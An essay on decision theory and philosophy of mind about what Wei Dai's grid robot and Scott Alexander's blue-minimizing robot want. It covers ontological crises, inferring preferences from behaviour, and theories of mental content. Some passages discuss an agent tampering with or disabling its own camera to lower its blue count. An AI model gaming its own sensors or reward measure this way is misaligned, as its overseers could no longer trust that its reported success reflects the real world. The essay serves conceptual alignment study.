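# What a simple goal-directed agent "actually wants" when its model of the world is wrong

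## The robot and the question about it

The grid robot is a thought experiment about what it takes to have a goal. The robot represents its surroundings as a flat grid of coloured cells and acts to leave as few blue cells in that grid as it can. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, described it in 2011 in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. He asked what the robot would "actually want", given that the real world is not a grid.

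The robot seems to want less blue, but it is unclear what would have to happen in a real room for it to get that. In its model, blue is a basic property of a cell. A real room has no cells, and nothing in it has colour in quite that way. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, usually assumes that the outcomes an agent ranks are ways the world could turn out, whereas this robot ranks possible states of its grid.

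### Alexander's robot

Wei Dai based his robot on the one in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a July 2011 LessWrong post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. Alexander's robot has a camera and a laser on a turret, and its program is only a few lines long. It moves forward a set distance, then sweeps the camera across the scene while computing the average red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue part of the image, and carries on.

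An observer would say that this machine destroys blue objects. Alexander offers two guesses about why. It could be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the US Department of Homeland Security could have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. He then gives cases that cast doubt on the description of the robot as a destroyer of blue objects. When a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. When somebody puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module that has human-level intelligence but cannot see the robot's code. Even if the module learns exactly how hologram projectors work, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram.

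Alexander thinks the mistake was calling it a "blue-minimizing robot". A more specific goal might save the name, such as minimising whatever the robot's present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting, because the new goal is just the old one with an exception added for each case it didn't fit. In his view the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". It finds something that looks blue and shoots it, with no goal behind this. If the Department of Homeland Security wanted to get rid of certain people in blue, that was the department's goal, and the robot's code did not capture it.

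Alexander told a commenter that the whole thing was a metaphor for people. The post was the first of sixteen listed in the LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, a series on reinforcement, self-deception, the limits of introspection and the degree to which people have goals.

### The objection, and Wei Dai's replacement

Wei Dai was responding to the objection that Alexander had picked too easy a target. A commenter wrote that Alexander's robot is not a consequentialist. Another comment in the thread gave the reason that the robot has no model of the world from which it could work out the consequences of its choices, so nothing in it steers towards any particular future.

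"Consequentialist" here describes a way of choosing, not the moral theory that judges acts by their results. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a consequentialist roughly as an agent that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. Such an agent must forecast what each option leads to, rank the forecasts, and act on the ranking. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist within chess.

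Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for the many systems that look like consequentialists but don't choose actions by predicting their outcomes. A program that has learned the video game Pong may simply repeat the moves that won last time, with no representation of what moving the paddle would do. Natural selection produces spiders whose webs catch prey, though the process involves no mind or forecast. Such systems keep resembling consequentialists as long as their surroundings stay the same. Natural selection did not adjust when humans took up birth control, because human DNA reflects what led to reproduction in the past. Alexander's robot is also a pseudoconsequentialist. In his story, the designer chose its program by predicting that it would have the right effect in a world with blue uniforms and no hologram projectors, but the robot itself makes no predictions.

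If that is right, the hologram and lens examples show little about people, because people look ahead at least some of the time and the robot never does.

Wei Dai granted the point about the robot but replied that humans being partly consequentialists does not seem to make the problem much easier. To show why, he imagined a robot that fires wherever Alexander's would, but through a different process. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of cells with intrinsic colour, meaning colour that does not depend on the lighting or the observer. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn it some other colour, and it assigns negative value to the existence of blue cells. This robot is a consequentialist, since it predicts outcomes, ranks them and acts accordingly.

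The grid robot also shoots at the hologram, because its camera detects blue and it predicts that a shot will remove the blue. After the shot, the camera still detects blue, and the robot makes the same prediction again because failure never changes it. Unlike Alexander's robot, which had no expectation about what its laser would do, the grid robot has a false one.

### What the robot is made of

Four terms are needed to describe this machine, and the grid robot is simple enough to show what each of them means.

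*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) defines an agent as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Alexander would deny that his own robot meets this definition. The grid robot at least has something inside it that functions as a goal.

The robot's world model is the internal representation it uses to predict the results of its actions. It consists of a grid, which the camera fills in, and a rule for how a shot changes the grid.

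The model's ontology is the range of things and states it can represent. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" more or less interchangeably, but the distinction matters here because a model can go wrong in two ways. It can contain a false entry, such as a cell marked blue because a lens makes a yellow object look blue. Better equipment would fix that. It can also be unable to represent what is there. The grid robot cannot represent a projector, a beam of light or the distance to a wall, and a better camera would not change this, since whatever the camera detects is still recorded as colours in cells. Wei Dai's question is about the ontology, and it would arise even if the robot never mistook yellow for blue.

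A utility function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states the agent ranks higher. In course notes on artificial intelligence from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, it is written as a function from states to real numbers. De Blanc specifies that these are the possible states *within the agent's ontology*. The grid robot's utility function takes only a grid as input and returns a number, so it is undefined for a room containing a grey projector and a shimmering blue image.

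De Blanc is concerned with agents that replace their ontology with a better one in which their utility function is undefined. He calls this an ontological crisis and points out that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals. The grid robot never faces this crisis because it never replaces its grid. Only people watching the robot can see the mismatch, because they have a better account of the room than it does.

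### One decision

Wei Dai gave no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative. Suppose the grid is three cells by three, and each cell is blue, yellow or grey. That allows 3⁹ = 19,683 different grids, which are the only states in the robot's model of the world. The utility of a grid is minus the number of blue cells, so it ranges from 0 for a grid with no blue to −9 for one that is all blue. The camera divides its image into nine patches, one for each cell, and marks a cell blue when the blue value of its patch passes the threshold.

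At each step the robot can do nothing or shoot one of the nine cells. It predicts that a blue cell will turn grey when shot and that any other cell will stay as it was.

One more ingredient is an addition to Wei Dai's description: each shot costs 0.1. Without a cost, a robot facing a grid with no blue in it would score all ten options at 0 and would have no reason to hold its fire. Alexander's robot does hold its fire when it sees no blue, and the two machines are supposed to behave alike. With the cost included, the score of an action *a* is

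score(*a*) = −(number of blue cells in the grid predicted after *a*) − 0.1 × (shots fired in *a*).

Now suppose the camera has filled in a grid with two blue cells.

| Action | Blue cells predicted | Cost of the shot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Shoot either blue cell | 1 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Shoot any of the other seven cells | 2 | 0.1 | −2.1 |

Shooting either blue cell scores highest, so the robot needs a rule to break the tie, such as choosing the cell that comes first in reading order. If the shot works and the next camera sweep shows one blue cell, the robot compares −1 for doing nothing with −0.1 for shooting that cell, and shoots again. Once the grid shows no blue, doing nothing scores 0 and any shot scores −0.1, so the robot doesn't fire.

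Only the order of the scores affects the grid robot's choice, because the robot is always certain what a shot will do. Any penalty above 0 and below 1 would produce the same shots. Arbital notes that an agent with uncertain forecasts, by contrast, needs a utility function, because it has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another against how likely each is.

This calculation only compares grids. The room affects what the camera writes into the grid, and the laser affects the room, but the real world does not enter the steps in between. If a blue shirt, a blue hologram, and a yellow ball seen through the inverting lens all produce the same grid, the robot computes the same ten scores and fires at the same cell. One commenter in the thread noted that unless the utility function includes a term requiring the grid to match reality, a robot able to tamper with its own camera could lower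 its count of blue that way just as well as with the laser. This robot's ten options do not include tampering, but its utility function would not penalize tampering if they did.

The chess program, like the grid robot, chooses only by comparing positions in an internal model. Nobody worries about what the chess program actually wants, because its ontology of sixty-four squares and a set of pieces is the right one for chess, and a position in the model corresponds exactly to a position on the board. The grid robot's model has no such exact counterpart in the world.

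### Three questions in one

"What does this robot actually want?" runs together several things that people could disagree about separately.

One question is whether the grid robot has a goal and, if so, what it is. This seems easy to answer by opening the robot up and reading its utility function, but it is much harder to answer from the outside. Wei Dai designed the robot to behave like Alexander's, which on Alexander's account has no goal, so an observer who sees only where the laser points cannot tell the two apart. Either behaviour is not enough to determine a machine's goal, or the difference in machinery matters less than was assumed in the objection about consequentialism.

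Suppose the machinery does settle what the goal is, and the goal is to have as few blue cells as possible. That goal may still have no definite meaning in the real world. Someone who wanted to help the robot would need to know whether to remove blue paint, switch off blue lamps, smash the projector or cover the lens. The utility function ranks 19,683 grids, and it ranks rooms only if something links rooms to grids. The camera provides one such link, but it does not distinguish a hologram from a shirt, and it is not obvious that the robot's goal should depend on the camera's mistakes.

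The robot has no reason to ask what it actually wants, as a commenter named steven0461 replied. Its designers might, if they wanted a successor with a better model and the same purpose. People might also ask this about themselves, if some of what they want depends on a model of the world that is wrong in the way the grid is.

Another participant in the thread answered all of these questions in a few lines. They guessed that the robot wants to take the action that minimises the number of blue cells according to its current model, and that this rule probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. They also considered the question of how to convert the robot's utility function into one about the real world more or less moot, since the robot would never agree to the swap. But someone could accept this account of the robot's goal and still think that a conversion exists, or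 agree that none exists and think this matters a good deal.

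## What goals fit the robot's behaviour

An observer who isn't allowed to open the grid robot can still put different things in front of it and watch where it fires. Each guess about the robot's goal implies how it should behave, so a few well-chosen scenes should rule out some guesses.

### Four cases

Take the nine-cell robot again, with its penalty of 0.1 per shot, and suppose that its laser burns the paint off whatever it hits and can also wreck a projector. It meets four scenes:

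- A crate painted blue fills one patch of the camera image.
- A grey projector occupies one patch and casts a blue hologram into another.
- Someone has put the inverting lens over the camera. The view contains a yellow ball, which reads as blue, and a blue crate, which reads as yellow.
- The lens is gone and a blue crate is in view, but the robot now has an eleventh option, a switch that turns its camera off for good. A dead camera reports no blue.

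The robot might want fewer blue cells in the grid it predicts, fewer blue surfaces in the room, or fewer blue readings from its camera. Or it might have inherited its designers' purpose, which in one of Alexander's stories was to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. For each goal, the table shows the best action for someone who has that goal and the robot's options, and who understands what is in the room. The exception is the column for the predicted grid, where the best action depends on the robot's own predictions.

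| Scene | What the robot does | Fewer blue cells in the predicted grid | Fewer blue surfaces | Fewer blue camera readings | Designers' purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crate | Shoots the crate | Shoot the crate | Shoot the crate | Shoot the crate | Hold fire |
| Blue hologram | Shoots the hologram, again and again | Shoot the hologram | Hold fire | Shoot the projector | Hold fire |
| Inverting lens | Shoots the yellow ball | Shoot the ball | Shoot the crate | Shoot the ball | Hold fire |
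| Camera switch | Shoots the crate, ignores the switch | Shoot the crate | Shoot the crate | Press the switch | Hold fire |

The predicted grid fits the robot's behaviour in every row. It almost has to, because Wei Dai defined the robot that way, and an outside observer never sees the predicted grid. Blue surfaces and blue readings each fit two rows, and both fail on the hologram. In that row, shooting the hologram scores −0.1 and holding fire scores −1. Shooting the grey cell where the projector stands is the only shot that would remove the blue, but it scores −1.1, tied for last with shots at the bare wall.

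Every entry in the designers' column is "hold fire" because none of the scenes contains a person in uniform. The entries also depend on what we assume about the designers. *The blue minimising robot and model splintering* describes a hypothetical case in which the robot learned by trial and error, with rewards for blasting blue objects. Its designers would then have wanted a machine that minimises blue, "just not designed particularly well", and their column would match the one for blue surfaces.

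Using the table to test goals assumes that the agent's beliefs are true. A person who wanted fewer blue surfaces would keep firing at the hologram if they were certain that it was a painted object and that the next shot would work. A mismatch between a goal and the behaviour therefore counts against the goal only if we also know something about what the agent believes, and we cannot observe the robot's beliefs or its goal directly.

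### Would it blind itself?

Some people in the thread under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* expected the robot to attack its own camera. One commenter thought it wants to avoid seeing blue. With a good enough model, they said, it would find a mirror and fire at the reflection of its camera, so it could never see a blue pixel again. They compared this to a person in pain, who may care more about stopping the signal than about the injury. Alexander used the same idea to argue that his robot has no such goal. If it wanted to minimise its perception of blue, he wrote, it would shoot once, at its camera, and then stay still until somebody turned it off.

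The grid robot would not do this. It uses its rule to predict what shots do to cells, and its model contains no camera. The natural way to add the switch is to have the robot predict that pressing it leaves the grid unchanged. With a blue crate in view, pressing the switch then scores −1, the same as doing nothing, while shooting the crate scores −0.1. With no blue in view, pressing and doing nothing both score 0, so even the smallest penalty for pressing makes it the worse choice. The robot also has no reason to shoot its camera's reflection in a plain mirror, because the reflection is just a grey cell, and shooting a grey cell lowers the score by 0.1 with no benefit.

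The robot could still destroy its camera by accident, for example by firing at a blue-tinted mirror, as another commenter suggested. The mirror's cell reads blue, so the robot fires, and the beam reflects straight back at the camera. But the robot fires at the mirror for the same reason it fires at a crate, and its prediction doesn't include losing the camera.

The commenter did say "if the model is good enough", and a better model makes the claim plausible. If the robot had a shutter it could open and close, and learned its predictions by comparing the grids before and after each action, it would find that closing the shutter clears all nine cells at once, which no single shot can do. But it would also find that shooting a hologram achieves nothing. A robot that learns enough to blind itself would normally also learn to leave holograms alone, so it would no longer be the robot Wei Dai described.

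This also weakens Alexander's argument as applied to the grid robot. The robot leaves its camera alone because its model gives it no reason to interfere with it. An agent that did want fewer blue readings would also leave the camera alone if it had to plan with the same model.

### A utility function that fits too well

One person replying to Wei Dai argued that the robot's rule for choosing actions probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. The hologram case seems to support this. Suppose the robot shoots at the hologram ten times. It predicts an improvement of 0.9 from each shot, or 9 in all, but the room ends up with the same number of blue surfaces as before, and the shots carry a total penalty of 1.0. Any utility function that falls as blue surfaces increase and falls as shots increase must rank this outcome below not shooting, whatever weight it puts on each.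 Counting the hologram as blue doesn't change the ranking, because the hologram is still there afterwards.

But a utility function can be about things other than blue surfaces. *Agents over Cartesian world models* sorts what an agent deals with into actions, observations, environmental states and internal states. Blue surfaces are environmental states, blue readings are observations, and the predicted grid is an internal state. A goal can also combine these categories, and one goal that combines observations and actions fits the robot's behaviour exactly.

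One possible goal gives the robot a point at every step where the camera reads blue and the robot fires at the blue, or where the camera reads no blue and the robot holds its fire. This is a utility function over the real world, because the camera and the laser are physical objects in the room. It gives a number to every possible history of the room, so it ranks all of them without contradiction. The robot gets full marks in all four scenes, and ten shots at the hologram earn ten points. Without the points for holding fire, an agent that looked ahead would protect holograms and put up more of them to have something to shoot at.

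One commenter in the thread said that the robot has no goal, and that at best it prefers the state "I see blue and I shoot" to the state "I see blue and I don't shoot". Others then looked for exceptions. If the camera is indestructible and the gun is not, the robot will wreck its own gun in front of a blue-tinted mirror, so perhaps it prefers *trying* to shoot. Somebody added that it wouldn't avoid a shot that damaged its program so badly that it stopped trying. One can keep rewording the goal to cover each exception, but eventually it becomes the goal of doing, at every moment, whatever the robot's program makes it do.

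Such a goal fits perfectly because somebody wrote it by copying down the robot's behaviour. We could do the same for a rock by giving it the goal of staying where it is. Since some goal of this kind would fit any possible behaviour, we learn nothing about the robot from the fit. Nor can we use the goal to predict what the robot will do in a fifth scene, because we would have to see what it does there before we could write that part of the goal. The commenter who proposed the "I see blue and I shoot" preference had a better test in mind for people. Under this test, a real goal still implies particular behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas a set of instructions covers only a few common situations.

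The reply to Wei Dai holds for utility functions that concern blue things, but not for utility functions in general. Its defender can reasonably say that only sensible utility functions should count, but that is an extra assumption about what goals are like, and we could not learn it by watching the robot.

### Why behaviour cannot separate a goal from bad planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Because people make systematic mistakes, any such method has to infer both the reward and the mistakes from the same behaviour.

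The reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state. The planner contains everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its reward, including biases and false beliefs, so the grid robot's mistaken prediction about holograms belongs to the planner. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

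Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, since a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. They also describe a few planner-reward pairs that fit every policy, which are easy to write out for the grid robot.

| What the robot wants | How it plans | What ten shots at a hologram are |
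|---|---|---|
| Fewer blue surfaces, and few shots | Looks one step ahead with a faulty prediction | Ten mistakes |
| To do whatever its program does | Perfectly | Ten successes |
| To avoid doing whatever its program does | Picks the worst action every time | Ten failures |
| Nothing | Fires at blue whatever the reward is | Neither good nor bad |
| More blue surfaces, and many shots | Makes the same faulty prediction and picks the action that looks worst | Ten small gains, by luck |

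All of these pairs produce the same shot in every situation, so watching the robot in more situations wouldn't distinguish them. Other gaps in what behaviour reveals are less serious. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the agent's choices nor its ranking of outcomes. Watching a perfect planner in enough different environments can resolve some of the remaining ambiguities, but not uncertainty about how an agent plans.

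This is a practical problem for anybody who wants to help the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible failure. The helper cannot rule out that reward function by watching the robot, because every reward function is compatible with the robot's behaviour.

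Occam's razor, which here means preferring the simplest pair, does little to identify the robot's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the middle three rows of the table come close to this minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. The pair in which the robot wants more blue is about as simple as the pair in which it wants less, since a program needs only two extra minus signs to turn one into the other.

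Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the remaining step but don't prove it. They say that for human beings, the pair we would find reasonable is probably a good deal more complicated than the silly ones. It has to record how strong each bias is, down to details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so the policy alone doesn't settle these details. They admit that complexity depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the reasonable pair is a single character, but they think the result holds for any language that isn't rigged.

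The grid robot's whole policy is "fire at the first blue cell in reading order, and hold fire if there is none". The reasonable pair needs a rule for predicting the next grid, a count of blue cells, a penalty for shots and a comparison of ten scores, so in most languages the policy would be shorter. Occam's razor therefore favours a description very like Alexander's, of a machine that finds blue and shoots it, even though Wei Dai built a forecast into the robot.

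In a blog post about the same result, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a special button, the agent switches to pressing a different button, and another press of the special button switches it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the original button, and the outsider's interference amounts to coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the other button, and the outsider has freed it from an obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys pressing. The inverting lens may similarly thwart the robot's desire to get rid of blue things, release a desire to get rid of yellow ones, or make no difference to a desire to get rid of whatever reads as blue.

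Readers of that post objected that a few modest assumptions would rule out the silly pairs. One suggested requiring the planner to be quick to compute and much better than chance at getting its reward. Another said they had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed enough to reject the idea that they were trying to do badly at everything. Armstrong agreed that any particular pair is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number of other wrong pairs remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing in the right answer by hand.

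The objectors have a point about the grid robot, where a short assumption narrows down the possible goals considerably. For humans, the two sides disagree about how many assumptions are enough, and nobody in the exchange wrote down a set that both accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

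We can easily get one such assumption by looking at how the robot works inside. *An algorithm with preferences*, a post that refers back to Alexander's robot, distinguishes what an entity does, what it is (its algorithm) and what it wants, which is an interpretation of the other two. Some algorithms have a slot for the goal, whose contents can be replaced without changing the rest of the algorithm. The grid robot has one, because an engineer could replace "blue" with "yellow" in its utility function and the same machinery would target yellow cells. Alexander's robot has a threshold one could change, but nothing in it compares outcomes, so any division into goal and planner has to come from the interpreter. If we assume that an agent wants whatever is in its slot, the grid robot wants fewer blue cells in its predicted grid, though this assumption is harder to apply to people, who have no obvious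 slot.

### Goals as controlled variables

Two commenters on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* proposed ways to identify goals from the outside without letting just anything count as a goal. One of them, Richard Kennaway, took his from control theory, the study of devices that hold some quantity near a set value. He thought that finding the program behind a goal explains the goal, as optics explains rainbows, and gives no reason to deny that the goal exists.

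In Kennaway's terms, a goal is the variable that a control system keeps near its reference value. For Alexander's robot, the variable is the number of blue objects and the reference value is zero. The robot fires when the difference between the two, called the error, is positive, and firing reduces it. Whether firing reduces the error depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its program. Similarly, a thermostat taken off the wall is only a switch that opens at one temperature and closes at another. The same switch keeps a heated room at a steady temperature, but if somebody puts a candle beside the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder.

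Kennaway argues that when the laser fails, the robot is still a control system, but one facing a disturbance too strong for it. A robot surrounded by laser-proof blue objects is simply failing to control its variable. This explanation works for laser-proof paint but less well for the hologram. The room with the projector may contain no blue objects, in which case the error is already zero and a system that controls the number of blue objects should do nothing. The grid robot, like Alexander's, keeps firing, so the controlled variable must be something else.

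A better candidate is the amount of blue in the camera's readings, and another commenter thought a control theorist ought to give this answer. The candle example supports it, since the thermostat keeps the temperature steady at its sensor, and keeps the room's temperature steady only as long as the two change together. On this version, the hologram is a disturbance that the robot can't overcome, and with the lens in place the robot succeeds by clearing away yellow things.

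Alexander objected that a machine with a genuine goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to reprogram it to build cars, while his robot would allow it. He also objected that a machine that wanted to see less blue would destroy its camera. Both objections have an answer in Kennaway's account. A control system reduces the error by the means it has, without searching for other ways to reach its goal, and it needs no further aim of being the best possible destroyer of blue. In the end, Alexander granted that the robot has goals in this sense, but he insisted that they are neither reflective nor independent of context.

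The control account gives the grid robot the goal of keeping blue readings few, which an outsider could discover by experiment. Thermostats and bacteria have goals of this modest kind too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a thermostat holds its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rewired those mechanisms would need a world model to track what each one does. The grid robot has a world model but never revises it, and in a rewired room it does no better than the thermostat.

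### Goals as what explains the action

Vladimir Nesov proposed a stricter test in the same thread. Under this test, a fact about the world is one of the agent's goals if the way that fact depends on the agent's action explains why the agent takes the action. The more of the action this dependence explains, the stronger the case for calling the fact a goal. For example, people carry umbrellas because umbrellas keep them dry. If umbrellas leaked, people would leave them at home, so the way dryness depends on umbrellas explains why people carry them, and staying dry counts as one of their goals.

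The test rules out the trivial goals from earlier. Nesov points out that an action can't be its own goal, because "the action depends on the action" is too simple to explain anything. The same seems true of the goal of doing whatever one's program does, since that only redescribes the action.

The test gives a clear result for the hologram, because the grid robot shoots it even though this doesn't change the blue in the room. The robot also shoots laser-proof paint, which its shots don't change either. Shots do reduce the number of blue surfaces in a room full of ordinary painted crates, but that can't be why the robot fires, since it still fires when its shots are useless. It fires according to what its camera reads, regardless of what the shots achieve.

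A shot's effect on the *predicted* grid completely explains why the robot shoots. If the robot's rule is changed to predict that blue cells stay blue when shot, then with one blue cell in view, every shot scores −1.1 and doing nothing scores −1, so the robot doesn't shoot.

Nesov accepted a similar verdict. He wrote that what the agent thinks it is doing doesn't matter, and that if its misconceptions are great enough, the real future won't explain its action, or will explain it in an unexpected way. One could then say that the agent is optimising a world that isn't ours. A similar comment drew the strange conclusion that if the robot's goal concerns a two-dimensional grid world, an extremely rational version of it, stuck in our world, might spend its time trying to influence such a grid elsewhere, for instance by signalling to two-dimensional beings who happen to be simulating us.

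Kennaway and Nesov thus disagree about the hologram. On the control account the robot is pursuing a goal and failing, but on the dependence account it has no goal in our world. The dependence account is closer to what people usually mean by acting *for* something, but it is much less developed. When asked how to detect such dependences in a black box, Nesov pointed to an earlier post of his, then withdrew the answer, saying he had missed the point. He later called his draft of a fuller explanation "just no good". Detecting the dependence is a problem for the grid robot because the dependence that explains its shots runs through the predicted grid, and nobody can change the rule for predicting grids without opening the machine.

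### Recovering the model from behaviour

An observer who could find out what the robot believes would have an easier time guessing its goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about when this is possible. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem covers the remaining direction, inferring the world model from the policy and the goals.

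Their agent accepts many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, and for each one has a policy. It need not be perfect. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance anybody could have, where δ is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone one can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

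√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves 101-step goals as often as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.07. If it succeeds only half as often as possible, the bound rises to 0.1.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Over many tries of the action, it can aim for the outcome to occur at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is low and "at most *r*" when *r* is high, so the value at which it switches shows roughly how often it expects the outcome. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

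The result is much stronger than fitting a model to behaviour after the fact. Older theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, show that an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and a certain utility function. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy of acting at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. Their own theorem assumes that the agent is competent at long tasks, which can't happen by accident.

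The theorem doesn't apply to the grid robot, because it requires an agent with many goals and the robot has only one. The robot also looks only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in the robot's model because nothing turns a cell blue again.

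A more versatile robot might take instructions, plan many steps ahead and carry a paint gun as well as a laser. It would still be wrong about holograms, so it wouldn't count as competent in our world. For such cases the paper has a variant that assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, and the procedure then returns that model. If asked to bet on how many of a hundred shots at a blue cell will turn it grey, this robot would always bet on the higher number, which would show that it expects every shot to work. Together with its endless firing at holograms, this would be good evidence that it shoots because of a mistaken belief rather than because it values shooting.

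To ask the question, however, the observer has to refer to cells. The theorem assumes a finite list of states, which the agent fully observes, and uses the same list to describe the environment, the goals and the recovered model. It recovers the probabilities of moving between these states but not the list itself, so an observer who had never thought of the grid could not use the theorem to find it.

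*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see the world only through imperfect observations. The goals still refer to the real underlying states, so, as Cifuentes remarks, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals are instead about observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. This applies to a robot whose goals are all about nine coloured patches, so its success at them need not show that it knows anything about projectors.

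Even with an agreed list, an agent's past behaviour is not always enough to predict its choices in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have watched it. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two internal models can agree about everything the AI has seen but favour opposite treatments when patients also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed, so the AI's past behaviour can't show which treatment it would pick.

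The grid robot is grounded in a room that contains only painted crates, and someone who had watched it only there could not predict what it would do about a hologram. The hologram room is even harder for this approach because Bellot and colleagues use the same set of variables to describe the agent's model and the real world, but the robot's model has variables for the colours of nine cells and none for a projector.

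## What a blue cell in the model stands for

The robot's model leaves out much of the room, but its blue entries might still stand for something there, such as a painted surface. If they do, the robot's goal is about the room, and the model's flaws only make the robot bad at achieving it. If they don't, no change to the room can give the robot what it wants.

Philosophers use "content" for what a symbol stands for. In the hologram room, the right way to help the robot depends on the content of a blue cell in its model. If the cell stands for a blue surface, the robot already has what it wants, because the room contains no blue surfaces, and a helper can leave the projector on. If holograms also count as blue, the helper should switch the projector off.

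### The world in which its beliefs are true

Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) takes this definition from a paper by Graham Oddie. By this definition, a man who spoons salt into his coffee, thinking it is sugar, wants sweet coffee, because his action would sweeten the coffee if the jar held sugar.

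If the grid robot's model were entirely correct, the world would be a grid of intrinsically coloured cells that stop being blue when a shot hits them. In that world its shots would reduce the number of blue cells, so it wants to reduce that number. Its ten shots at the hologram show this desire just as well as ten shots at painted crates would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from a simpler theory without the clause about beliefs, on which wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. On that theory, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The grid robot would count as wanting a warm spot on the wall behind the hologram, since that is all its shots achieve there. A more careful version counts only the actions that the agent *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. Alexander's original robot has no beliefs, so on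 this version it has no desires.

Even with the clause, Stalnaker's definition doesn't settle whether the robot wants less blue or more grey, because in the robot's model every shot that removes a blue cell also adds a grey one. To find out, we have to change its beliefs. If it predicted that shots turn blue cells yellow, a robot that wanted more grey would stop firing, but this one would still fire at a lone blue cell, because firing would score −0.1 and not firing would score −1.

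Oddie objects to the definition with the example of Radioman. A demon has put a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. By Stalnaker's definition he wants radios to be on, which seems wrong if he sees no point in it. Somebody could make the same complaint about the grid robot, because its utility function makes it act without seeing any point in what it does. Some other theories of desire would support the complaint. On one theory, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. On another, due to Timothy Schroeder, it means using representations of the thing to drive learning from reward. The grid robot feels no pleasure and never learns, so it wants nothing on either theory.

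Even if we grant that the robot has desires, we can't use Stalnaker's definition to work out what a blue entry stands for, because we need to know the content of the robot's beliefs before we can apply it. When I said that the robot's beliefs would be true in a world that is a grid, I assumed that the belief "cell five is blue" is about a cell with intrinsic colour.

If the belief means only that there is a blue surface in the direction of the fifth patch, an ordinary room of painted crates could make it true. The robot's desire would then be about rooms like that one.

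### What makes the robot record blue

Causal theories of content hold that what a representation stands for depends on what caused it, not on what it looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces them to Dennis Stampe, who asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both of them. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, and it would still be one if it looked nothing like her. The robot's grid could likewise be a terrible likeness of a room and still represent the room, because the room caused the grid's contents.

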